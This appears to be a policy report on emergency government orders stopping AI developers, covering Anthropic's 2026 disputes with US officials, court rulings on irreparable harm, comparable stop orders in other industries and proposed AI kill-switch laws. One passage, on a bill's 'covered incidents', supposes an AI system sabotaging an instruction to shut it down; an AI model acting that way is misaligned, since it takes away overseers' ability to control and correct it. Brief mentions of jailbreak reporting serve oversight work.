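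- **Early access:** Officials can test major new models and their safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- **Warnings:** Anthropic will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test its fixes.
- **Joint research:** It will set up dedicated teams and give the government a significant amount of computing time for testing and research.
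- **Common standards:** It will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security standard for leading AI developers.

These take staff time and computing, and the early testing could delay future releases. Not all of this work results from the order, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for almost two years and describes the list as a mixture of old work and new proposals. Some of it could prevent another order. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to find and use. If officials and Anthropic had shared such a scale in June, they could at least have argued about the same questions.

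Officials kept the power they had used. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* on July 2 that US AI policy was "still a mess," and Bove called the new relationship a fragile truce. One person told Axios that the episode had created a "de-facto licensing regime," in which companies wouldn't dare cross the White House. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 after talking to officials.

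The order is now a permanent part of Anthropic's disclosures to investors, as FutureSearch had predicted. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the June restrictions and warns that similar actions could happen again, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. The company adds that such actions could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the outcome.

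Lawyers write such warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, and Anthropic's run to about 94 pages, so the passage doesn't prove that any harm occurred. But investors still see the risk disclosed after the order has ended. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a related warning that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A foreign business that lost Fable 5 overnight has at least as good a reason to ask for that protection.

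## Do courts treat a company's losses under such orders as reversible?

US courts usually treat lost money as reversible, because a later judgment can repay it. They make an exception when the company can't recover the money, which is usually the case when the federal government causes the loss. In 2026 two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic and found that the company was likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that no later judgment or payment can repair. Only one of the courts acted to prevent that harm.

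### What a company has to prove

A lawsuit against the government can take a year or more. A company that can't wait asks for a preliminary injunction, which blocks the government's action until the court has decided the case. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to restrict the Navy's use of sonar because it could injure whales. The company has to show four things:

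1. It is likely to win the case.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides is in its favor.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

When the government is the defendant, courts treat the last two factors in the test for a preliminary injunction, the balance of equities and the public interest, as one question. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court ruled that the lower courts had been too lenient in accepting a mere possibility of irreparable harm.

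Lost sales normally don't meet the second part of the test, irreparable harm. In *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985), gas companies asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to suspend an order from the energy regulator. The court refused, holding that economic loss alone is not irreparable and that the harm must be certain and great, not theoretical. But it recognized an exception for a loss that threatens the existence of the business.

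The Supreme Court had already applied that exception in *Doran v. Salem Inn* (1975). Bars on Long Island challenged a town's ban on topless dancing and said they would lose much of their business and perhaps go bankrupt. The Court ruled that the risk of bankruptcy was enough, because a company that no longer exists gains nothing from winning its case. A start-up with four months of cash could use this argument against a 90-day order, but Anthropic probably couldn't, because it has well over a year of cash.

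Damage to a company's reputation and goodwill can also count as irreparable harm, since lost customer trust is hard to value in money, but the company needs evidence of it. In *Herb Reed v. Florida Entertainment* (2013), a dispute over the name of the singing group The Platters, the Ninth Circuit accepted that such harm can qualify but reversed the injunction because the plaintiff hadn't proved any.

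The most important exception here is for money the company can't recover. Nobody can sue the US government for damages unless Congress has allowed it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal orders, lets a court cancel an order but not award damages for it. So even an ordinary loss of sales can count as irreparable.

Legally irreparable harm is different from lasting damage. If an order costs a large company $1 million that it can't reclaim, the loss may qualify even though it hardly changes the company's position. A much larger loss may be reparable if someone has to compensate the company. A law that compensated companies for mistaken emergency orders would therefore also make those orders harder to block in advance.

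### What the Pentagon did

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to all uses except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop both exceptions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created mainly with foreign saboteurs in mind, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the Pentagon.

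Anthropic refused, and the government took four measures:

| Measure | Latest ruling |
|---|---|
| President Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology | Blocked in March 2026, and again in August |
| Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked in March, and again in August |
| Supply-chain designation under a defense procurement law (section 3252) | Blocked in March, struck down in August |
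| Supply-chain designation under a second procurement law (section 4713) | Left in force in April, upheld in September |

None of these orders was temporary. Hegseth called his decision final and said the relationship had been "permanently altered," and the six months he allowed were only for switching to other suppliers. The case therefore can't show whether a company recovers from a short interruption. It is still relevant because judges had to decide, on evidence, how badly a government measure could hurt a leading AI company and whether anything could repair the damage later.

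### The evidence of harm in March

Anthropic sued in California on March 9, and Judge Rita Lin ruled on March 26. Her ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), lists what the company had lost in the first weeks:

- Three customers that worked for the government ended their contracts or received instructions to do so.
- Three deals worth over $180 million in total fell apart just before closing.
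- One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration from Claude to a competitor's model.
- More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and some potential partners demanded the right to end their contracts at will.

Anthropic had expected several hundred million dollars of annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, growing to billions within five years. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that the measures could cost it from hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars of 2026 revenue, depending on how broadly customers interpreted them.

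Customers had good reason to be confused. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that Hegseth's ban on contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all." He knew of no law that authorized it, and when Lin asked, he said he didn't know why Hegseth had announced it. But law firms had already told their clients to check where they used Anthropic's products and to prepare alternatives. The ban did damage even though it was never enforceable, and the government couldn't undo that damage by saying a month later that the ban had no legal effect.

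The government gave two main replies to Anthropic's claims of harm. It suggested that Anthropic could recover its losses by suing for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims. Lin rejected this because Anthropic was challenging policies that shut it out of government work, not asking for payment under a particular contract. The government also said it didn't currently intend to enforce the ban on contractors. But it wouldn't agree to an injunction against the ban and said it was still assessing the situation, so Lin considered the danger immediate enough.

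Lin found irreparable harm on several grounds. The measures probably violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and courts in the Ninth Circuit treat the loss of constitutional rights as irreparable. The company was also losing control over its reputation. The government didn't dispute that Anthropic had no way to obtain compensation, so its financial losses were probably irreparable too.

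Another AI company couldn't count on all of these grounds. If officials stopped its training run over a suspected technical flaw, the company might have no free-speech claim and would have to base its case mostly on lost money and reputation.

Lin went further and wrote that the evidence showed the measures "would cripple Anthropic." The figures in her ruling show serious harm more clearly than crippling harm. She didn't need to find that the company might fail, because a loss it can't recover counts as irreparable harm even if the company survives.

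### Less intrusive measures

Section 3252 allows a designation only if the defense secretary determines in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth repeatedly stated that none were available, but neither the official record nor his six identical notices to Congress discussed any. Lin inferred that he had probably never made the reasoned determination the law required.

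The obvious alternative was for the Pentagon to stop using Claude if it didn't trust it, which everyone involved in the case agreed it was free to do. A rule like this would be useful for emergency orders because it makes officials explain why they can't use a narrower order, such as one isolating a single cluster. A judge can also quickly check whether they have done so, as Lin could see that the explanation was missing without understanding how AI models work.

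### The August ruling

Judge Lin gave her final judgment on August 27. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but not on its argument that the president had exceeded his powers. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism.

By then the government had a new argument about harm, which was that Anthropic was still speaking freely, its valuation had risen, and agencies had not terminated its federal contracts. Lin replied that this was because the injunction had restored the earlier situation. The government had also not rebutted Anthropic's forecast that, without an injunction, the company would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and multiple billions of dollars of 2026 revenue overall.

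She applied the same standard to the government when it asked her to delay the new injunction by seven days. She refused because the government had obeyed the first one for five months without identifying any resulting harm.

### A second court left a designation in force

Under the law behind the other designation, challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic asked that court to suspend the designation while the case continued. The test for such a suspension is much like the one for an injunction. Three judges refused the request on April 8 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

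The judges agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they described it more narrowly than Lin had. They saw the company's interests as mainly financial, since it hadn't shown that the designation had stopped it from speaking. The size of the loss was unclear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly that the vast majority of customers would be unaffected, and had told his staff that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the app store. But Anthropic had documented potentially large losses that it had no means of recovering, so the judges counted them as irreparable.

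Anthropic still lost, because the judges gave more weight to the military's interests during an active conflict. They called the harm to Anthropic "relatively contained" and did not want to make the Pentagon keep using a supplier it no longer wanted. Other AI companies will probably face the same difficulty in an emergency, since a company can prove that its losses are irreparable and still have to bear them if officials can point to a serious enough danger.

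On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation itself by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also found that the Pentagon had treated Anthropic fairly by promptly explaining the designation and then letting the company contest it. When national security is urgent, the law permits officials to act first and hear the company afterwards, and an emergency AI order would probably work the same way.

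The two courts applied different laws. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by "an adversary," while section 4713 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person," which is easier to apply to an American company. They also disagreed about the same conduct, which Lin saw as punishment for criticism and the D.C. Circuit majority saw as a reasonable response to a supplier that had refused an essential contract term.

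On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

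### Did Anthropic's growth prove the prediction wrong?

Because Anthropic grew so fast in 2026, it is tempting to conclude that the company exaggerated and that Lin was wrong to believe it.

The prediction assumed that all the measures would stay in force, and they didn't. Lin delayed her March injunction by seven days so that the government could seek emergency relief from the appeals court, but it never did. The full set of measures lasted about five weeks. After that, customers who might have left in April or May no longer had to choose between Anthropic and their government work.

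Even if the measures had caused the predicted loss, anyone looking only at Anthropic's growth would have concluded that they did no harm. If they had stayed in force and cost the company $3 billion by the end of September, its revenue for the first nine months would have been $30.2 billion instead of $33.2 billion, or about 12 times the previous year's figure instead of 13.

The growth doesn't confirm Lin's finding either. Rao's estimate was a forecast by a company seeking an injunction, and the injunction kept anyone from testing that forecast. The publicity may even have won Anthropic some customers. The strongest evidence is still the contracts and deals lost in the first weeks, which total hundreds of millions of dollars, not billions.

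Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. The two California rulings treat the billions as a forecast of what would happen without an injunction, and don't establish that the company has already lost that much.

The revenue figures are more informative about the designation that the D.C. Circuit left in force. Anthropic grew very quickly despite this ban, which was limited to Pentagon work. That fits the court's description of the harm as contained, although customers may have stayed partly because they expected Anthropic to win.

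### A European judge suspends an interim order

EU courts also start from the view that money can usually repair a financial loss. A company can sue EU institutions for damages, so it normally has to show some other kind of harm before a judge will suspend an order.

IMS Health managed to do this in 2001, in case T-184/01 R. The company sold data on medicine sales in Germany, organized by a map that divided the country into 1,860 areas. Drug companies had built their own work around the map, and competitors said they couldn't sell their data without it. In July 2001 the European Commission ordered IMS to license the map to its competitors as an interim measure while the Commission finished its investigation.

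The president of what is now the EU's General Court provisionally suspended the order in August, and in October he extended the suspension until the court could decide the main case. He thought there was a serious dispute about whether the Commission had applied competition law correctly, and that many of the market changes caused by the order would be very difficult or impossible to reverse. Once competitors had used the map to win customers, cancelling their licenses wouldn't automatically bring those customers back to IMS. The Commission withdrew its order in 2003, before the court ruled on whether it was lawful.

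The judge was asking about economic reversibility, although he didn't use that term. An AI developer could make a similar argument if the Commission ordered it to withdraw a model under the AI Act. The comparison isn't exact, because IMS had to help its competitors directly, while an AI company under a stop order would lose customers to competitors that kept operating. IMS could also point to doubts about the legal basis of the order against it, and a company whose model really was dangerous would have a much weaker case.

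### What judges can assess in days

A judge can quickly check whether a law authorizes an order and whether officials gave the reasons that law requires. The judge can also fairly easily establish whether the company could sue for its losses, how much cash it has and which contracts it has already lost.

Technical claims take longer to check. On March 17 a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, told Lin that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it had no access to the models once they were running on the military's systems. A week later Michael dropped the claim in a second statement and discussed only the risk from future updates. A judge ruling within three days of the first statement would have had to weigh a danger that the government soon stopped alleging.

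Future losses are even harder to estimate. Judges can count cancelled contracts, but they can't observe what customers will do next year or how fast the company would have grown without the order. In March, Lin had about a month of evidence and a forecast in which the highest figure was many times the lowest. If an order had begun only two days earlier, a judge might have no cancelled contracts to count.

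Even a fast court may be too slow for a short order. Lin ruled 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the D.C. Circuit took four weeks to decide on a suspension. At Lin's pace, a suit filed on the day of the June 2026 directive would have won Anthropic at most one day of relief before officials lifted the controls, and a seven-day delay like the one she granted in March would have eliminated that day.

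A company can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within a day or two. Anthropic asked for one in March, but Lin chose the slower procedure so that both sides could submit more evidence. In an emergency, a judge would have to choose between ruling on very little evidence and ruling after much of the damage had happened.

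## How have other companies fared after temporary stops?

Governments have temporarily stopped companies in many other industries. Some of those companies recovered within months, but some of their operations never restarted. The stated length of an order did not reliably predict how long it lasted.

| What officials stopped | Stated length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors, March 2011 | Three months | The reactors never restarted |
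| New deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, May 2010 | Six months | Under five months, then about five more without new permits |
| US supplies to ZTE, April 2018 | Seven years | 89 days |
| New users of Didi, July 2021 | Open-ended | 18 months |
| ChatGPT in Italy, spring 2023 | Open-ended | Four weeks |
| Empire Wind, April 2025 | Open-ended | About a month |
| Revolution Wind, August 2025 | Open-ended | 31 days |
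| Revolution Wind, December 2025 | 90 days, extendable | 21 days |
| Empire Wind, December 2025 | 90 days, extendable | 24 days |

The cases in this list were chosen to include both recoveries and permanent losses, so they can't show how often companies recover. Studies of interrupted drug trials are better evidence for that.

### Germany's three-month stop became permanent

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. The state of Hesse closed two of them, the utility RWE's Biblis A and B, on March 18, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*. In May the government decided to close all 17 German reactors over the next decade, and the temporary closures became permanent, as Industrial Info Resources reports.

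Three idle months didn't damage the reactors, which operators regularly shut down to refuel. But the order meant that Biblis would stay shut unless politicians approved the restart of an old and unpopular plant months after a nuclear disaster, whereas before it would have kept running if they did nothing.

The accident might have closed these reactors even without the suspension. Public opinion had turned against nuclear power, and the government also set closing dates for newer reactors it had never suspended. But it let those reactors run for years longer, while the suspended ones never ran again. Part of that difference is due to age, since a phase-out would start with the oldest plants.

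RWE sued immediately over the forced shutdown of its nuclear plant and won. Germany's highest administrative court dismissed the state of Hesse's appeals in January 2014, according to Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*. By then the ruling could only help RWE claim money, and the company sought €235 million. E.ON and EnBW, two other utilities, sued three years after the shutdown for €380 million and €261 million respectively, according to World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*.

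DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* reports that EnBW lost because, the judge explained, it had not immediately used every legal means to avert the damage. In April 2011 the company had publicly doubted that the shutdown was legal but said it wouldn't go to court. An AI company might also stay out of court to keep on good terms with officials, as many regulated companies do. Under a rule like the German one, it could then lose any right to compensation.

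Germany's Constitutional Court found a further right to compensation in 2016. According to Sustainable Energy Law (2016), the right covered only investments that companies had made between December 8, 2010, and March 16, 2011, and that the phase-out had made worthless.

### ZTE paid to end a seven-year ban

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying from American suppliers for seven years. Officials had caught the company lying about how it had punished those responsible for illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American microchips, and on May 9 it announced that its main operations had ceased, according to AP's *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban* (2018).

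The department lifted the ban on July 13, after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and put $400 million in escrow, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). *ZTE Update*, a note by another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, describes the ban as suspended for ten years. ZTE could therefore operate normally, but officials could still threaten to bring the ban back.

ZTE quickly returned to profit. It lost about 7 billion yuan in 2018 as a whole but made a profit of 276 million yuan in the last three months of that year, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. actions forced ZTE to drown in red ink last year* (2019).

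Most of the damage probably came from the settlement and not from the stop. Dai (2018), in *ZTE expects to report loss of at least US$1 billion*, reports that ZTE had made a profit of 2.29 billion yuan in the first half of 2017. If it had earned at that rate throughout 2018, its profit would have been about 4.6 billion yuan:

total damage in 2018 = 4.6 + 7 = 11.6 billion yuan

At the exchange rate in Dai's article, the $1 billion penalty came to about 6.7 billion yuan. That leaves about 4.9 billion yuan, or $0.7 billion, for the stop itself. The estimate doesn't include contracts that competitors won in those three months and kept in later years.

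### Didi's rivals kept signing up users

Didi is China's largest ride-hailing company. On July 2, 2021, two days after Didi sold shares in New York, the Chinese government began investigating its data security, according to TechNode's *Didi gets approval for new user registration, closing the 18-month investigation* (2023). Officials stopped Didi from registering new users and had app stores remove more than two dozen of its apps. People who already had the app could keep using it.

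Didi's market share fell from 90% before the order to 70% between March and August 2022, according to Caixin's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023). Its competitors could still sign up new riders while the order was in force. Consumer apps constantly lose users and have to replace them. An app that loses 2% of its users a month and can't add any will have about 70% of them left after 18 months.

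The ban ended in January 2023, and Didi returned to the app stores in the middle of that month. Its market share began to recover immediately. Hedgeye (2023), an investment research company, calculates from government data that Didi gained almost two percentage points in January, about a tenth of the 20 points it had lost.

Pandemic restrictions also hurt Didi in 2022, as The Low Down's *Our thoughts on DiDi’s 1st annual report after delisting* points out. But the restrictions affected riders on every app, so they explain a fall in Didi's total rides better than a fall in its market share. The order is the more likely cause of the lost share.

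Didi survived and was still the market leader after 18 months, partly because it had a lot of cash. The Low Down estimates that it could have lasted two more years at its 2022 spending rate. Its shareholders did worse. Didi left the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022, and officials fined it $1.2 billion a month later. When the ban ended, it was still unclear when regulators would allow a new listing, according to Fortune's *Didi is out of Beijing’s doghouse* (2023). It is hard to say how much of Didi's value the order destroyed, because the investigation, the delisting and a wider crackdown on Chinese technology companies overlapped.

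### Italians found ways around the ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. More Italians also began using tools to bypass internet blocks.

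Kreitmeir and Raschky reached a different result in their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which analyzed daily output from more than 36,000 programmers. Without ChatGPT, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The earlier result therefore isn't strong evidence that such a ban halves programmers' output, even briefly.

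Other users may have been affected for longer. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes research in which the information gap between investors widened during the ban, especially for Italian companies that few analysts followed.

None of this work measured what OpenAI lost because of the ban. The rise in bypass tools suggests many customers still wanted the same product, which is encouraging for a company hoping to win them back. But ChatGPT had few close competitors in the spring of 2023. Programmers who lost access to a model today could switch to another, as Anthropic's customers could in June 2026.

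### Wind farms lost little per day but risked missing their ships

The Trump administration has stopped several offshore wind farms during construction. It halted Empire Wind, a project off New York owned by the Norwegian company Equinor, in April 2025. In August it halted Revolution Wind, which the Danish company Ørsted was building off New England with a partner. On December 22 it suspended all five offshore projects then under construction, on national security grounds. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Director’s Order* (2025) to Equinor set a 90-day suspension that the bureau could extend, and left open whether the project would have to be cancelled.

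All five projects won emergency relief in court, according to NRDC's *Courts Blow Back the Trump Administration’s Offshore Wind Freeze*. Revolution Wind got its first injunction 18 days after it sued and its second in less than two weeks. At the first hearing, Judge Royce Lamberth said there was "no question in my mind of irreparable harm" (WBUR, 2025).

Each day of delay was expensive but affordable. Revolution Wind put its losses at $2.3 million a day during the first stop, according to E&E News' *Offshore wind scores rare win in Trump era*, and at more than $1.4 million a day during the second, according to The Maritime Executive's *Revolution Wind Receives Court Injunction Against Trump’s Stop-Work Order*:

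31 × $2.3 million + 21 × $1.4 million = about $100 million

That is 1.6% of the project's $6.2 billion cost. Other developers claimed larger losses. Dominion, which was building a wind farm off Virginia, estimated its losses at $5 million a day for an idle ship, crews and stored equipment, ENR reports.

Ørsted's accounts let outsiders check one of these predictions. In its prospectus for a share sale, the company estimated that the first stop was costing it up to $15 million a week on its half of Revolution Wind and another $10 million a week on its Sunrise Wind project, according to S&P Global. At those rates, 31 days would have cost about $110 million. Ørsted's *Interim report* (2025) records a write-down of 0.5 billion Danish kroner for the stop, or about $75 million. In the same quarter, the company wrote off five times as much because of US tariffs. It still raised 60 billion kroner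 from the share sale, which it completed in October.

The specialized ships the projects depended on were a much bigger worry than the daily cost. Few ships in the world can install offshore turbines, and they are booked far in advance. If Revolution Wind lost one ship it needed, it couldn't get it back until at least 2028, according to Power Technology. Delay also threatened Empire Wind. In its complaint, *Empire Leaseholder LLC v. Burgum* (2026), the company said that the suspension blocked its construction loan and that a 90-day delay would probably end the project. Its lawyers later told the court that termination was likely if work didn't resume by January 16, and that the company could lose about $5.3 billion, as Lundgren reports. Equinor announced on January 15 that it would resume construction, according to GBH's *Vineyard Wind joins in as second project wins court relief* (2026).

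The company said one more day could have turned a limited loss into the loss of the whole project. By comparison, it put the cost of the entire April stop at $200 million.

However, these deadlines may have been more flexible than the companies claimed. In September 2025, Revolution Wind's lawyers told the court that its ships had to finish by the end of the year. In January the deadline was February 22, which left 41 days to install the last seven turbines, according to Riviera's *Construction of Revolution Wind to resume*. The company installed the last turbine in September 2026, so it missed both dates. Presumably it kept its ship longer or found another. Weather and technical problems may also have contributed to the delay. The project still reached full operation in October (Schuler, 2026, *Ørsted’s Revolution Wind Reaches Full Operations After Trump Administration Shutdowns*).

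The December orders also stopped more work than their apparent purpose required. Officials worried that spinning turbine blades would confuse military radar. Empire Wind hadn't installed any towers or blades yet, but the order still stopped it from laying cables. An order that covered only the turbines would have let the company stay closer to its schedule.

### The projects recovered but the industry didn't

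Sunrise Wind has all its foundations in place and should be fully operational in the second half of 2027, according to *A third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational* (Gallucci, 2026). Ørsted (2026) said all its construction projects were on schedule and within planned costs in the first half of the year, though a company can revise its schedule and budget after a delay.

New offshore wind projects have almost disappeared. Gallucci reports that BloombergNEF, a research company, once expected the United States to build 39 gigawatts of offshore wind by 2035 but now expects 5.9 gigawatts, which covers only projects that were already complete or under construction when Trump took office. The stop orders can't explain all of the 85% drop, because the administration has opposed offshore wind in many other ways, but no investor in a new wind farm could ignore the orders. Even Revolution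 Wind isn't entirely safe, since the Interior Department asked a court in October for permission to reconsider the project's approval.

The same could happen to AI companies. A company might get its model back within weeks but find no one willing to finance its next computing cluster.

### Drilling jobs grew when forecasters expected losses

An oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and caused the largest oil spill in US history. The Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling there on May 27, according to Resources for the Future's *What Did the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling Moratorium*. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, predicted in *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010) that the Gulf would lose billions of dollars in economic activity.

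The job losses that forecasters expected in Louisiana didn't show up in the overall figures. Aldy (2014), in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, found that employment and wages rose in the state's coastal parishes, especially in those most dependent on oil.

This doesn't prove that the moratorium was harmless. Aldy estimated the combined effect of the moratorium and the spill, which brought an enormous cleanup effort to the same places at the same time. Employment in a parish can also rise while a drilling company there loses its contracts. The case is more useful as a warning that people who predict the damage from an order often leave out the emergency's other effects, including government spending.

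Officials ended the drilling moratorium in October but issued no new permits until the following March, according to The New American, a conservative magazine. Even after an order ends, a company that needs further approval to work is still stopped in practice.

### What happens after a hold on a drug trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can put a drug trial on clinical hold, which stops it until the developer addresses the agency's concerns. Of these measures, a hold most resembles pausing a training run, because it interrupts work on an unfinished product. Holds are also common enough to study as a group.

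*Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) found 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021. Twenty-nine were for toxic side effects and took a median of 74 days to resolve. Seven concerned manufacturing and took a median of 108 days. Both medians are similar to the FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit on final orders.

After FDA holds for toxicity, small and medium-sized companies lost a median of 15% of their market value, while the median change for large ones was zero. A large drug company has many other products, but a small one may have only the drug on hold. The sample is small, and the figures don't show how much of the lost value the smaller companies later regained.

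The FDA puts cell and gene therapy trials on hold disproportionately often, according to CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024). Of 33 such holds announced from 2020 to 2022, the agency had formally lifted about 80% by the time researchers finished counting, after an average of 6.2 months. It most often asked for changes to the trial's plan, which a developer can usually make.

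A hold doesn't necessarily ruin a product. Clinical Leader (2024) reports that the FDA put two holds on Lyfgenia, a gene therapy for sickle cell disease, and later approved it.

Leaving out unresolved cases makes the average stop look shorter than it was. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* includes them, sorting 298 suspended trials into those that ended early, resumed or were still on hold. But the drug companies had suspended all of these trials themselves, so the results can't show what government orders do.

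### Which of these lessons apply to AI developers?

Competition is the main reason to be cautious about applying the wind farms' recovery to AI companies. Revolution Wind sells its electricity to three utilities under long-term contracts, so no rival could take its customers while it was stopped. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use and can leave quickly. Didi and Nvidia's H20 chip are closer comparisons. Didi lost a fifth of the market even though it kept serving its existing users. An AI company that had to withdraw its main model would probably lose customers faster than Didi did.

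Cash matters for an AI company much as it does for a drug developer. A start-up with one model is like a small company with one drug. Anthropic is more like Didi, with enough money to survive a long stop but no guarantee of regaining its market share.

Scarce inputs are a smaller problem for AI developers than for wind farms. A stopped company may lose its rented machines, but it can move a training run to any cluster with enough similar chips, while a wind farm needs one of a few ships. Officials could reduce the risk by asking a company which contracts and deadlines fall within the order's period. They should check the answers against the contracts, since Revolution Wind survived two missed deadlines.

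The length of a stop probably matters more in AI than in most of these industries. A wind farm that opens six months late sells the same electricity, but an AI model loses value quickly when its release is delayed. A stop as long as Didi's, which lasted 18 months, would span several generations of models.

**A clear way to end the order** best separates ZTE and most of the drug developers from the German utilities. ZTE could pay a penalty, and the drug developers could change their trials, but no repair or payment by the owners of the old reactors would have satisfied the government. Anthropic was in the better position in June 2026 because it could fix the flaw officials had named. If officials came to see large training runs as too dangerous in general, an AI company would be in the utilities' position, and a 90-day order would give officials time to prepare a permanent ban.

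## Who should certify that an order is reversible?

Germany's three-month reactor stop was officially temporary but not in practice, so an official's assurance that an order is temporary isn't enough. If the law allows fast action only when it is reversible, someone has to decide whether a particular order qualifies. None of the main powers and proposals assigns that decision to anyone.

### What the current texts require

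Five texts show the range. One is the "is informed" letter, which the US Commerce Department already uses to tell a single company that certain exports now need a license.

| Power or proposal | Who decides | Time limit | Review | How an order ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | None | Reconsideration, then the D.C. Circuit | No rule |
| California's recommendations | The state | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
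| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | None | EU courts | No rule |
| "Is informed" letter | Commerce Department | None | Mostly internal | The department withdraws it or grants licenses |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Hearing, then a federal court | When it meets criteria written in the order |

Rep. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. The sponsor's draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the secretary order any "proportionate" action, up to a full shutdown, once a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force meanwhile,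 and the request would count as refused if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

The bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights, which helps make an order technically reversible. Proportionality doesn't help make an order economically reversible, because a permanent shutdown could be proportionate to a bad enough incident.

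California's plan is less detailed. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system. A company that cooperates would therefore keep control of how its system is shut down, which makes a clean restart more likely.

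The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate." The Commission can hold talks with the company first and may accept binding commitments to reduce the risk. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds urgent interim measures, which can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the company broke the AI Act. The regulation sets no maximum length for these measures.

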